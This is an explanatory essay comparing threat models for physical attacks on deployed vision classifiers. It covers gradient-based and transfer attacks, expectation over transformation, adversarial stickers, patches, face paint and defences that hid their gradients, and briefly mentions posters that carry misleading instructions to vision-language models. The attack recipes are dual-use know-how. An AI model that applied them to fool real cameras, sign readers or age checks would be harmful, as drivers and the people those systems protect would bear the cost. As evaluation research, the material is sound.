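# Choosing a threat model for physical attacks on deployed vision classifiers

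## How vision classifiers are attacked and what a threat model states

A vision classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. Carmakers use classifiers to read road signs, online shops use them to check whether a customer looks old enough to buy a product, and a household robot needs one to tell a cup from a knife. Almost all vision classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled images. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to alter an image so that a network misclassifies it (NIST, 2025). The changes are often too small for a person to see. Researchers call an input designed to cause such a mistake an adversarial example.

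In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file, so the network receives exactly the pixels the attacker chose. A physical attack changes the scene, object or face in front of the camera. Early cases cited by NIST include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign. Physical attacks are harder because distance, angle, light and lens all alter the pattern before it becomes pixels, so researchers who compute such patterns usually optimise them over many simulated views. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on camera-based perception, 14 of them physical.

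A threat model is a written statement of what an evaluator assumes the attacker wants, knows and can do. Evaluators need one because an attacker with enough power can always fool a classifier, so no test can cover attackers in general. For cameras in everyday use, evaluators disagree about what to assume. Some assume an expert who computes a deceptive pattern from the model's mathematics, while others assume an untrained person with tape or make-up. Certification bodies tend to rank attackers by how much effort their attacks take.

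### The model and the system around it

In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a classifier is a function C(x): X → Y, where x is a list of d numbers (for an image, the pixel values) and Y = {1, …, L} is the set of categories. The network first computes scores, typically one per category, and then picks the category with the highest score. If there are only two categories, a single score and a threshold are enough, and an attacker only has to push the score across the threshold. For example, a facial age check might refuse someone whose age it estimates at 17.6 years and pass someone it estimates at 18.1.

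*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as one component in a product's pipeline. Other software prepares the input and acts on the output, a person sometimes reviews the result, and some inputs never reach the model. In a car, the pipeline may also include a tracker that follows a sign over many video frames, a map and other sensors.

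Attacks can exploit this gap. Apruzzese and colleagues describe one in which a picture turns into a different picture when the system shrinks it to the size the model expects. The attack succeeds even though the model labels the shrunken picture correctly. In another, researchers projected flat "phantom" figures, and real cars stopped for them because the designers had prioritized pedestrian safety. The gap can also work against the attacker. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. When they tested physical adversarial objects on video, the model's output came close to the attacker's goal in only some frames, and they proposed using this inconsistency to detect attacks. They also found that many vulnerabilities came from the ordinary program logic that combined several models' outputs,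 which improving the individual models would not fix. An attack success rate measured on a model can therefore overstate or understate the attack's success against the system that contains it.

### What a gradient gives an attacker

A very simple classifier might have 100 inputs, each a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each input by a weight of either 0.1 or -0.1 and adds the results. If the total is above zero, it answers "stop sign". Suppose a photograph scores 0.3, and the attacker may shift each input by at most 0.05.

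An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but 100 shifts together lower it by 0.5, from 0.3 to −0.2, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

An attacker who does not know the weights could choose the direction of each input's shift by flipping a coin. The shifts would then mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and the typical drift is about 0.05 (0.005 times the square root of 100), a tenth of what the informed attacker achieved. To get the score below zero, more than 80 of the 100 shifts would have to lower it by chance, which happens less than once in a billion tries. The picture and the size of the shifts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from knowing which way to shift each input.

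That list comes from the gradient, which gives, for each input value, the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly. In the toy case the gradient is the weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. If ε is the largest permitted shift, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs, the score can move by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though the shift in each input stays the same. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the informed attacker moves the score by 50 and the coin-flipper by about 0.5.

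Neural networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same trick to work, and that the necessary gradient costs little, because the routine that trains the network can also compute it. Their recipe for the change η to an image x is

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J measures how wrong the output is, θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. In words: shift every pixel by ε in whichever direction makes the answer worse. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong after a shift of 0.25, which people could still read through without difficulty. A neural network for all ten digits got 89.4% wrong. Random noise proved a poor stand-in even for training a defence. A network that had practised on random shifts still misclassified 86.2% of the gradient-made images, against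 17.9% for one that had practised on gradient-made images. All of this was digital, on small and tidy pictures, so the figures show the value of knowing the direction and say little about a sticker on a road.

### Attacking without the target's gradients

An attacker with the model's architecture and weights has white-box access and can compute gradients directly. Of the 29 attacks in Li and colleagues' table, 20 assume white-box access. An attacker targeting a sign reader sealed inside a car works in the black-box setting, without knowledge of the model's internals, but this rules out fewer attacks than one might expect.

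An attacker without access to the target model's internals can use a transfer attack, which means obtaining or training a substitute model, computing the adversarial example on it and using that example on the target. For this to work, the substitute must be close enough to the target, according to the *Black-Box Transfer* entry in the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. In an early measurement of how much effectiveness is lost in transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues found that their digit-recognition network misclassified 40.9% of adversarial images computed with gradients from a similar network that was trained differently. This was less than half the error rate for images computed with its own gradients.

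Attackers can build a better substitute when the target uses public components, because a target that is a black box overall can still contain a white-box part. In *TAPDreamer* (2026), an attack on robots, the attacker has no access to the parts that predict what will happen next and choose the robot's movements. But the visual encoder, which turns camera images into numbers for the other parts, is publicly released, and its gradients are enough to compute a disruptive patch. The patch replaces pixels in the camera image, so the attack as specified is digital.

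An attacker can also use repeated queries. If the toy classifier reveals its score, the attacker can submit the photograph, change one input, submit it again and calculate that input's weight from the difference in scores. Finding all the weights takes 101 queries. Real images have far too many inputs for this, but NIST describes methods that need fewer queries. Score-based attacks estimate the gradient from the model's confidence scores, while decision-based attacks use only the final label to trace the boundary between two categories. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

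A thousand queries are easy to send to an online service, though MITRE's *Black-Box Optimization* warns that the victim may be monitoring it. They are much harder to make when each one requires holding a new object up to a camera. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) assumes that an attacker cannot obtain the images from an approaching car's camera in real time, and requires patterns that work across cameras and classifiers. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that systems stop answering after several wrong inputs. Their own attacks seldom succeeded on the first try, even when the attacker had complete knowledge of the software.

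Finally, the attacker can work without an algorithm. MITRE's *Manual Modification* covers people who change whatever they suspect the model relies on and keep trying until something works. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of knocking over a stop sign, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

Any attack that doesn't use gradients is called gradient-free, whether it relies on queries or guesswork, so the term covers attackers with very different knowledge and skill. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), the attacker puts a small scratch on a camera's lens or cover to corrupt its distance estimates. The attack uses no gradients, but designing the scratch requires approximate values for the focal length, aperture, sensor size and focus, plus an optimisation procedure that scores candidate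 scratches on a substitute model. A child who pencils on a moustache before an age check is also making a gradient-free attack, but needs none of this. Readers told that a system "withstood gradient-free attacks" therefore need to know which kind of attacker the testers had in mind.

### The parts of a threat model

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a stated threat model, a claim that a model is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since somebody can always imagine a stronger attacker. This reason for stating one applies even outside security. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, adds that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into goals, knowledge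 and capabilities. For physical attacks, it helps to split capabilities further into access, permitted actions and resources, and to add the order of moves, which Gilmer and colleagues treat as part of the rules.

An attacker may want to cause any error or a specific one. If y is the true category, an untargeted attack succeeds when C(x) ≠ y for the altered input x, and a targeted attack succeeds only when C(x) = y\*, the category the attacker picked. The difference is large on the road. The near-infrared study associates untargeted and hiding attacks mostly with disruption, whereas a targeted attack could make a car speed up at a stop sign. For a yes-or-no age check, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

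The terms for an attacker's knowledge are the ones most often used inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found one that used "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model but not its training data, and another that used "gray-box" for nearly the same attacker. One paper described its attacker as having both "no access to the target model" and "API access to the target model" in a single sentence. Apruzzese and colleagues propose replacing these labels with a statement of whether the attacker's knowledge of each component is perfect, limited or zero. For example, an attacker may know every weight of the model but nothing about the software that crops the image first.

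An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes physical access to surroundings or exposed sensors, remote access to signals, and privileged access to stored data and software, and does not assume that one attacker has all three. Physical access itself varies widely. The attacker who scratches the lens needs time alone with the victim's camera, about as long as routine parking or servicing allows. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attacker never touches or queries the target. He knows little more than the model's name, and places a poster or sign with misleading instructions where the camera will see it.

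The action space is the set of inputs or changes that the rules allow. Most academic work defines it by a perturbation budget, a limit ε on how far the altered image x′ may lie from the original x, written D(x, x′) ≤ ε. In the toy case, ε was 0.05. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces, from changes that no human could detect to any input at all. They also ask who chooses the starting point, which a budget does not specify. A person walking up to a face scanner can arrive in disguise, and there is no original image that the input must stay close to.

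An attacker's resources include money, equipment, time and expertise, and simple counts, such as the number of queries, measure them badly. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in evading detectors of fraudulent web pages. The winners used the fewest queries, 320 against 608 for third place. But the winners were two people who took 42 days and relied on deep knowledge of web code, while third place went to one person who finished in 12 days.

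The outcome can depend on whether the attacker or the defender commits first. Gilmer and colleagues note that if the attacker commits first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train a new model on them. If the defender commits first, the model has to withstand attacks not yet invented, including ones tailored to its defences. Software often changes slowly, so the defender may be slow to respond even when the attacker seems to have committed first, as with a printed sticker on a sign. Evtimov and colleagues found that other code depended on the exact behaviour of the old model, so known weaknesses went unfixed for long periods.

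### Finding an attack and carrying it out

"Expertise" in a threat model can mean the skill to find an attack or the skill to carry it out once somebody has found it. Smartcard evaluators have separated the two for years. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, calls the two phases identification and exploitation in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Identification ends with a script that describes the attack step by step, and the evaluators assume that a different person then follows the script on another copy of the device. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, observes in *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) that finding a software attack often takes strong expertise, while published tools may let anyone carry it out.

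Computed stickers fit this pattern well. Computing one requires someone who can run an optimisation on a neural network, but applying it takes only a printer and a minute alone with the sign. Other attacks still take skill to carry out. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display on a traffic sign, which works on cars whose cameras lack an infrared filter. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, but shops don't sell such displays, so someone with basic electrical engineering skills has to build each one. The pencilled moustache takes almost no skill at either stage.

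Much of the argument about realistic attackers confuses finding an attack with carrying it out. "No ordinary person could do this" is usually a claim about finding the attack, and it is no longer reassuring once someone has posted a working file online. How often that happens is an empirical question. ENISA treats free sharing as a worst case, since criminals who profit from a technique have reason to keep it from their rivals.

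## The case for assuming an attacker who computes gradients

Researchers who attack classifiers with gradients argue that if a model withstands an attacker who knows everything about it, the evaluator doesn't have to guess which attackers it will face. They rarely claim that many people would use gradients to fool a shop's age check.

The idea comes from cryptography. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone designing a defence to assume that the attacker fully understands how it works, and they trace this advice to a principle Kerckhoffs published in 1883. A defence may still keep some secrets, such as fresh random numbers drawn for every image, provided the attacker knows which distribution they come from. The principle rules out defences that stop working once somebody learns the design, an approach security engineers call "security through obscurity". Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues applied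 the same reasoning to cars in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle and extract a close approximation of its model, and that anyone who wants to build lasting defences has to measure them against powerful attackers.

A test against a weak attacker proves little, because the attacker may fail through its own weakness and not because the model is robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. An attacker with white-box access can do everything a black-box attacker can do, and more. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner would grant any attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the right to query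 it. They also reject limits on computing time, since a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second.

Keeping a model secret doesn't prevent gradient-based attacks, because an attacker can compute a pattern using the gradients of a substitute model. How well this works with physical objects was an open question in 2017, and later experiments have partly answered it.

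White-box testing has become the default in research. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers favour it because the strongest attacks measure robustness most accurately, and it spread because researchers publish their models and defences. The second reason reflects researchers' own access to models and has nothing to do with who attacks deployed cameras.

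### Computing a pattern that survives a camera

The basic attack is an optimisation problem:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

J again measures how wrong the output is. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often defined as the largest shift in any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on that size. A common choice for small colour pictures is ε = 0.031, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

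In the toy classifier with 100 inputs, one step solves this problem exactly because the gradient equals the weights everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes. The attacker therefore takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, resets any pixel that has changed by more than ε to that limit, and repeats. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 repetitions.

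A pattern optimised for one exact grid of pixels often loses its effect when viewed through a camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) solved this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by including the camera's variability in the optimisation, a method they called expectation over transformation.

Suppose pattern A fools a model with probability 0.99 from straight ahead but only 0.05 from the left and 0.05 from the right, while pattern B fools it with probability 0.70 from all three directions. An attacker who optimises for the frontal view picks A. An attacker who optimises the average picks B, which scores 0.70 against 0.36. The general version replaces the three directions with a whole distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, distances, lighting changes and camera noise:

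maximise E[log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x))].

E is the average over transformations drawn from T. P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen category y\* given the altered object x′ under transformation t. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible differences d from the original object. In each round the attacker draws a batch of random views, computes each view's gradient back through the simulated camera to the object's surface, and adjusts the surface in the average direction.

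Athalye and colleagues used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a publicly available classifier would label it a rifle, a category they had picked at random. Of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 "rifle", 16 something else wrong and 2 "turtle". It classified a baseball as an espresso in 59% of photographs. In simulation, it assigned the target label to 200 such objects an average of 83.4% of the time.

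However, the wider the range of conditions a pattern has to survive, the larger the change it generally needs. An attacker who wants a pattern to work from every angle usually can't also make it invisible, so most physical attacks use patterns that people can see but are likely to ignore.

### Spectacle frames, stickers and patches

The early physical attacks on faces and road signs are now of historical interest. They targeted models from the 2010s, and their success rates apply to those models, not to whole systems.

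In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the face recogniser's architecture and weights but controls only her own appearance. They confined the change in her appearance to a pair of printed spectacle frames, so they had to use colours that a printer could reproduce. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), credit them with two penalties that became standard tools, one for abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels and one for unprintable colours.

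Three of the researchers wore the frames themselves. When they tried only to avoid recognition, they succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they tried to impersonate randomly chosen people, two succeeded about 88% of the time and the third 16% of the time. For these tests, the team had retrained the last layers of a published network to recognise either 10 or 143 people, far fewer than a police database holds. The team also demonstrated impersonation against a commercial recogniser without knowing its internals. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, the same group's 2019 follow-up, reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

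Eykholt and colleagues did the same for road signs, with this objective:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)].

M is a mask that is zero everywhere except where a sticker may go. The first term keeps the change small, and NPS is the penalty for unprintable colours. The last term averages the error of the classifier f over many images xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and shrinks the sticker to match the sign in each image. Because y\* is the category the attacker wants, a low error means a successful attack. The images included real photographs from different distances and angles, since simulated views can miss physical effects. To place the mask, the team first let the optimiser change the whole sign, then put stickers shaped like graffiti where the changes were concentrated.

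Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the researchers' first classifier report a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 stationary positions, which ranged from 5 to 40 feet away. From a car driving at up to 20 mph, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded at only 67% of the stationary positions. But the researchers had built both classifiers themselves, one of them for only 17 kinds of sign, and did not test any car's own sign reader. They had also cropped every image to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, the average success rate fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other.

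A patch attack uses the same idea but limits the area the attacker can change instead of how much each pixel can change, so a small region can take almost any colour. This suits physical attacks because someone can print a patch and stick it on an object without matching the object's surface.

Critics soon found a gap in the sticker results. Before a car can classify a sign, it has to find the sign in the scene, using a program called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data that the sticker team had shared and reported that the attack failed against standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported an improved attack that worked on a detector called YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes this as part of a longer exchange, in which critics showed that existing attacks failed under realistic conditions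 and attackers then optimised for those conditions. Defenders of the worst-case position take this as evidence that an attack's failure today is a poor guide to whether attacks will fail next year. That seems fair, although each new success also required the attackers to have full access to the target.

### Defences that hid their gradients

The strongest historical argument for this position comes from digital attacks. In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, accepted papers on nine defences whose designers argued, without a mathematical proof, that the defences withstood white-box attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine under the conditions each paper had set. Seven relied on hiding their gradients, and of those, six failed completely and one failed partly.

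A model hides its gradients when the attacker's usual calculation returns nothing useful even though a damaging change exists. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of on-off flags, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change, such as from 0.66 to 0.67, leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero and an optimiser has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still flip a flag, and enough flipped flags can change the model's answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the real encoding forwards but calculated the gradient as if each flag were a smooth ramp. The resulting directions were slightly wrong but accurate enough to find damaging changes.

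Other defences hid their gradients with randomness, or with a chain of computations so long that the gradient shrank or exploded during backpropagation. The table lists four of the seven defences. Accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still classified correctly.

| Defence | Why the usual gradient failed | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
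| Thermometer encoding, used alone | On-off flags have no slope | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing images or rebuilding them from clean pieces | The steps have no usable slope, and some are random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Every run gives a different gradient | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" an image before classifying it | The gradient vanishes along a long chain | 46% | 9% |

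Most of the designers had run gradient-based attacks, seen them fail, and concluded that the model was robust. The designers of the resizing defence dismissed a stronger attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke it with expectation over transformation, the same averaging method used to make a turtle that is classified as a rifle from different angles. Another randomised defence had been tested with only a single step along the gradient from one random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced its accuracy to zero.

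Thermometer encoding also shows that testing against weak attacks can lead to a less robust model. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, had a reported accuracy of 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while a network with adversarial training alone kept about 50% under the same attack. Adding the encoding made the model worse because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding hindered, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

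There had been a warning sign. Adversarial images computed on a different model had cut the accuracy of the combined defence to 67%, when the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. A black-box attack should never beat a white-box attack that works properly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several more symptoms of hidden gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
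- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses.
- A bigger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

These experiments altered image files, mostly by tiny amounts, so the percentages don't carry over to a camera in a shop, but the lesson for evaluators does. Seven teams assumed a fully informed attacker on paper, yet each overestimated its defence because nobody attacked it as well as such an attacker could. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner conclude that every defence needs an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Their warning signs also give evaluators who favour gradient attacks a reason to run gradient-free ones, because those expose broken gradients.

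### Patterns that hold across models and conditions

By 2026 many researchers regarded the camera problem as largely under control and the unknown model as the harder problem. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes transfer between models as the main obstacle to practical physical attacks. A pattern computed on one substitute model tends to exploit that model's peculiarities. Using several substitutes helps only if their gradients don't cancel out, as they do when one model's gradient points toward a lighter car door and another's toward a darker one.

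Liu and colleagues designed a camouflage for cars using four detectors whose gradients resembled one another as little as possible. They divided the car's surface into small squares and realigned the conflicting gradients within each square before combining them. In a driving simulator, the camouflage lowered the confidence of detectors not used in the design below 50% in about 80% to 82% of cases. In a physical test on a 1:18 scale model, it did so in 71% to 73% of cases. The study did not test a full-sized car in traffic, where the results could differ.

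In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) computed a thin ring around the edge of a road sign that leaves the number or arrow uncovered. They printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the photographs. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases on the model used to compute it, and in 43% to 52% on three other models. This is decent physical evidence that an attacker can get useful gradients from a substitute model. But the success rate fell with distance, and a car would normally need to read the sign from more than 1.5 metres away.

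Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches that work at a distance. When a camera is far away, neighbouring colours blend and fine detail disappears, so they made the optimiser build its patch from larger blocks of colour. The patch was meant to stop YOLOv2, an older detector, from detecting the person carrying it. On image files, their best patch cut the detector's average precision, a measure of how reliably it finds people, from 100 to 16, while a patch of random pixels cut it only to 92. For the physical test, they showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard celebrities, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The new patches usually beat an older design, but their performance was erratic, and with real people who moved and turned they failed in most cases. The team also physically tested the patches on models they hadn't been computed for, and wrote that the results were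 "not good enough to be reported". Few researchers disclose such failures, so published transfer rates are probably higher than the average attempt achieves.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of computing a face-paint pattern from the effect of the paint itself. The patterns are stripes or chevrons, and gradients set only their width, angle and colours, so someone can paint one in 5 to 10 minutes. The study tested ten face recognisers on photographs of 20 people. Average accuracy was 99.5% on bare faces, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the best computed pattern, so about three quarters of the drop came from the calculation. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) found a similar split with a much larger total effect. On footage from two surveillance-style cameras, the target model recognised people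 in 47.6% of frames without make-up, 33.7% with random make-up and 1.2% with computed make-up, although the attackers didn't know the model.

These comparisons are the physical counterpart of the coin-flipper in the toy example, and they support the claim that gradients give an attacker an advantage over random choice. They don't show that an untrained attacker would do as badly as the random patterns did, because a person who thinks about which parts of a face to cover isn't choosing at random.

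The face-paint study also shows how misleading simulation can be. When an image generator added the best pattern to photographs of faces, average accuracy fell to 26.2%. On real painted faces it was the 80.2% given above, and five of the ten recognisers stayed near or above 94%. The simulation ranked the patterns correctly, so it is useful for choosing a pattern but poor for predicting how often the pattern will work. However, several participants couldn't unlock their phones with their faces painted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones require a closer match than their test did, and a stricter requirement makes recognition easier to avoid.

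### Cheaper attacks and the worst case

The main objection is that real attackers have easier options that need no optimiser, such as knocking over a stop sign or holding up a photograph. Some of the field's leaders share this worry. In a talk called *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini, who co-wrote both the advice to assume full knowledge and the study of the ICLR defences, asked whether the field had produced any real attacks. He checked attacks for new ideas, a real system and a threat model, and some of his examples had only the first. He urged colleagues to attack real systems with realistic threat models, and suggested content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, none of which involves a camera pointed at the physical world.

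One reply is that low-effort attacks are easier to notice. Sharif and colleagues observe that someone who wears heavy make-up to evade a bank's cameras may attract the attention of everyone else in the bank, while a person in patterned glasses can plausibly blame the software. This argument works where people are watching, but it is much weaker for an age check that a teenager takes alone in a bedroom.

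The worst case is the highest error that any change in the action space can cause. No attacker can exceed it with a change from that space, however they found the change. An evaluator who knows the worst case for all black and white stickers of a certain size therefore has an upper limit on the error that an expert or a child with a roll of tape can cause, provided the tape also fits that description. A test with an untrained attacker gives no such limit for the expert.

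This reply is correct if the evaluator knows the worst case, but an attack reveals only the worst change it found. The designers of the broken ICLR defences mistook a failed search for an upper limit. A mathematical proof can supply a true upper limit. Two other ICLR papers that year offered such proofs, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left them out of their study.

The other condition is that the attacker stays inside S, which someone with a roll of tape has no reason to do. In the toy classifier, the worst change within a budget of 0.05 per input lowers the score by 0.5. Putting black tape over ten inputs that each have a brightness of 0.8 and a weight of 0.1 lowers it by 10 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the attacker doesn't need to know what a gradient is. The logic alone guarantees the limit only inside S, so experiments are needed to show how often a limit carries over from one action space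 to another.

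## The case for assuming an untrained person with everyday materials

An attacker with a roll of tape doesn't have to stay within a perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues focused on this problem in their 2018 paper, arguing that most research on defences assumed rules that no real attacker has a reason to follow, and that work to improve security should start with what people would plausibly try. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped make small pixel changes the standard test four years earlier, so the criticism came partly from inside the field.

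### The rules that defence papers assumed

Gilmer and colleagues found nearly the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may alter it by no more than ε, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. They examined the scenarios used to motivate such work, asking whether a real attacker would face these limits and whether someone with the same goal would choose this method over one unrelated to machine learning.

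Most of the scenarios were unconvincing. One blog post described drivers altering their licence plates so subtly that only a traffic camera misreads them. But people can review the photographs, and a misread plate guarantees a review. Mud or a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would work better, because it would also stop a human reviewer from reading the plate. A research paper described a cheque that a bank's machine reads as a larger sum than the one written on it. The bank would reverse the payment once a clerk looked at the cheque, so ordinary forgery would probably work better.

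The budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel usually makes a large numerical change, but hardly any viewer will see it. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow explained that the budget made models easy to test automatically, because the original label still holds if the change is small enough. He called the result a toy game for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem". *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, likewise found that many papers claimed security consequences but very few presented a concrete threat model.

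### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may put in front of the classifier. The narrowest action space is the indistinguishable perturbation, where the attacker is given an image and may change it only in ways no person could detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to work this way and found no compelling case. Subtlety sometimes helps attackers, but one who can't make an invisible change can still make a visible one.

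With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker still can't choose the starting image, but he can change it as obviously as he likes as long as it shows the same thing. For example, someone might stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, while software searches for copies of the broadcast. He can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, and his viewers will put up with it because they want to see the fight.

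A non-suspicious input can be anything a person would take for real. For example, a site might ban a group of people and keep all their faces in a database. Cameras search for them, and guards who don't know the banned faces check that every visitor's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group only has to get one member inside, in any disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face.

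In the content-constrained case, the attacker can build an input from scratch as long as it delivers some payload. A spammer, for example, can compose a picture however he wants, provided the advertisement reaches the reader. The unconstrained case allows the widest range of inputs. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face can show it anything.

The same disguise can fall into different attack spaces depending on who is watching. The banned group's attack would be unconstrained if there were no guards. No guard watches a teenager take an age check alone at home either, so that attack is also unconstrained, like the one on the stolen phone, whether or not a drawn-on beard fools the check.

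Some recent work on road signs has moved towards the middle of this range. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) requires altered signs to look realistic and inconspicuous, and reports a study in which 121 people judged them. Its patterns, which include pandas, are meant to resemble street art. These signs are non-suspicious inputs, so the changes to them don't need to be invisible.

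These categories leave open what the attacker knows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers receive each model's code and weights and may submit any image that human judges agree is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. A single confident mistake breaks a defence. Removing the perturbation budget therefore doesn't imply an unskilled attacker. Gilmer and colleagues' alternative to the patterned spectacles was a high-quality prosthetic disguise that would also fool a guard, and few people could make one. The case for assuming an untrained attacker also depends on easy methods working and on many people being in a position to use them.

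### What works without any skill

Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence then available for handwritten digits. Many people had tried to break it under its own rules, and none had succeeded. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of each picture, the defence failed completely. They also drew a line across the picture at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. They made both changes to image files, but anybody can draw a line on a real object with a pen.

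An even simpler method changes nothing. In what the paper calls the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out what happens if the attacker then keeps repeating that image. If the classifier's error rate is r, finding a mistake takes 1/r tries on average, so out of m submissions the share that succeeds is about

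(m − 1/r) / m.

If a classifier has an error rate of 2% and an attacker makes 10,000 submissions, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find an image it gets wrong. Resubmitting that image produces a wrong answer in roughly 99.5% of all submissions. To hold this share to 5%, the classifier could make only about one error in 10,000 ordinary images.

The main text of the 2018 paper recommends reducing errors on ordinary and randomly altered images as the remedy. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a subsection under his own name. He argued that security depends on whether an attacker can easily find and repeat an error, and that reducing the number of errors would only make the search longer. In 2019 he therefore proposed research on models that keep changing after deployment.

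Many defences against gradient attacks also increase the error rate on ordinary images, which makes the test set attack easier. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one such defence was worth having only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs, which for a sign reader would be one sign in fourteen. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) derive a break-even rule in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. If a model has accuracy A, a share p of inputs are attacks, and every error does equal harm, a robust model is worth using only if it gives up less than A × p in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the extra cost of training it. Defences are easier to justify when a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary error, as it easily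 could on a road.

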